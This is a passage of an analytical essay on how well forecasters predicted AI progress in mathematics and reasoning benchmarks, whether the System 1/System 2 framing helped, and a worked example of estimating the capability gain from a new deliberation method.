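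Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it passed that score before the end of 2025. Forecasts for research mathematics seem to have been further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of this happening by December 2027, but he reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

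He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. On the curves he had in mind, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, because both are doublings.

In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern suggested that o1-style training might raise scores once, after which progress would return to normal. Epoch AI's later trend study found that reasoning models had also improved faster. Forecasters could not use the split to choose between a one-time rise and lasting acceleration, because a newly added ability could produce either.

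Forecasts over a shorter period did better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. o3 had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent, so at least some participants could probably see the new trend beginning. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

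A detailed scenario called *AI 2027* made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measured quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the split, because Todd didn't record who used it. Company leaders may have done well because they had seen unreleased models. But forecasters could clearly identify the same opportunity with other methods. In December 2023, six months before Aschenbrenner's essay, Davidson and colleagues used a survey of existing techniques to predict that cheap improvements after pretraining would continue to make models more capable. Aschenbrenner's essay cited their results.

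Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do to some extent but misses abilities it lacks entirely. A 2016 table of what AI could do, for example, included neither programming nor mathematics. For such tasks, he would start from the computation the human brain uses, the available training data and how hard it is to get feedback. On this basis he expected AI to reach human level at scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution has had much longer to give people efficient ways to perceive and move.

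This approach makes forecasts less precise. Erdil estimated a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, mostly from an assumption about how much computation it would take to discover the right algorithm. He treated that amount as equally likely to fall anywhere across about 15 orders of magnitude, expected researchers to cover three of them by 2030, and halved the resulting 20 percent to allow for errors in the model. A different range would give a different answer. Still, his inputs, unlike "System 2", are quantities that someone can try to measure.

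### Whether the split helped

The best argument for the split is that it drew some people's attention to the right source of gains, which was working through a problem before answering. In 2021 "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced a test of competition problems, argued that larger models alone would not be a practical way to solve it. Forecasters expected little progress within a year. By mid-2022 the best score had risen from about 5 to 50 percent. Google's Minerva reached that score by writing out 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. A trend fitted to immediate answers would have missed this gain, but someone who asked how a person would do on the same problems without scratch paper had a reason to expect it.

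Brown had seen search transform poker programs and noticed that language models had nothing comparable. He rightly thought a similar method was worth looking for, though he was wrong about how long finding one would take. Knowing what to look for may be enough for a researcher choosing what to work on, but a government deciding when to prepare for a new ability also needs a date and some idea of how large the advance will be.

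Forecasts based on the split have a poor record on those questions. The split led Aschenbrenner to expect a jump and Kambhampati to expect a stall. Aschenbrenner based his figures on a board game and a guess about how fast people think. The most useful sceptical forecast, which was about checkable answers, did not depend on a theory of human thought.

Hindsight probably makes the split look better than it was. o1's builders explained their work in terms of System 1 and System 2, so o1's success made earlier remarks about System 2 seem prophetic. Forecasts that slow thinking would come from some other invention, which then failed, are easier to forget. The sceptics' errors were selected in a similar way, since Aschenbrenner chose LeCun's prediction as an example of a failure. Brown's forecast comes from his own recollection of a private conversation four years earlier. These seven cases show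 that the split allows opposite forecasts, but not how often people who used it were right. A fair count would have to include every such forecast made before September 2024.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a company announces a new way for AI to deliberate. Many copies of a model argue for different answers, question one another and then agree on one. A forecaster wants to know how much this would add to ability across a certain kind of work. The inputs are invented except where the table gives a source:

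| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per tenfold inference compute | 8 points | A trial on tasks with checkable answers |
| Affordable budget | 100 times the usual cost | Users would pay $100 for a task instead of $1 |
| Gain per tenfold training compute | 10 points | Older and newer models without the method |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Half | A sample of the work |
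| Gain that remains without feedback | 37 percent | McFadyen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, 9.3 points against 25.2 |
| Usual yearly growth in effective training compute | Tenfold | Aschenbrenner's trends for hardware and algorithms |

The forecaster can now estimate the jump:

1. A hundredfold budget is two orders of magnitude, so the gain on checkable tasks is 8 × 2 = 16 points.
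2. On the other tasks it is 16 × 0.37, or about 6 points.
3. With half the work of each kind, the average gain is about 11 points.
4. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10 to the power of 1.1, or about 12.
5. At the usual rate of tenfold a year, this is worth about 13 months of progress.

The strength of the base model could change this a lot. Suppose the method adds 1 point for each tenfold increase in compute on an old model, 4 on a newer one and 8 on the best one. A forecaster who tested only the old model would estimate an average gain of about 1.4 points and dismiss the idea. Davidson and colleagues found that many improvements work only on large enough models, and they did not know how the gains change as training compute grows. The forecaster should therefore test several models and use a range for the next one. If the method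 adds 4 to 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the jump is worth about 7 to 20 months.

If users spend 100 times the usual amount at first and then triple their spending every year, the method adds about 2.6 points a year to the 10 that training provides. That makes progress about a quarter faster for as long as spending keeps growing and the curve doesn't flatten.

Time, as well as money, can limit the budget. Brown told Latent Space that if a model thinks for three weeks, researchers need at least three weeks to evaluate it before choosing the next experiment. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, evaluation had already become a bottleneck when models began thinking for hours. Copies of a model working in parallel would cause less delay than one long chain of thought, but they would still have to wait for one another's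 arguments.

Compute-equivalent gain lets us compare these effects, but a large gain may apply to only a few tasks. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tests. The forecaster should separately report the 16 points for checkable tasks and the 6 for the rest, alongside the average.

Forecasting the release date requires a separate judgment about the company's plans, such as a 60 percent chance of release within a year. The forecaster should record this judgment before the release, along with the test, the budget and the expected average gain of 5 to 17 points. A gain outside that range would count against the estimate of how much the method helps, and a late release would count against the date forecast.
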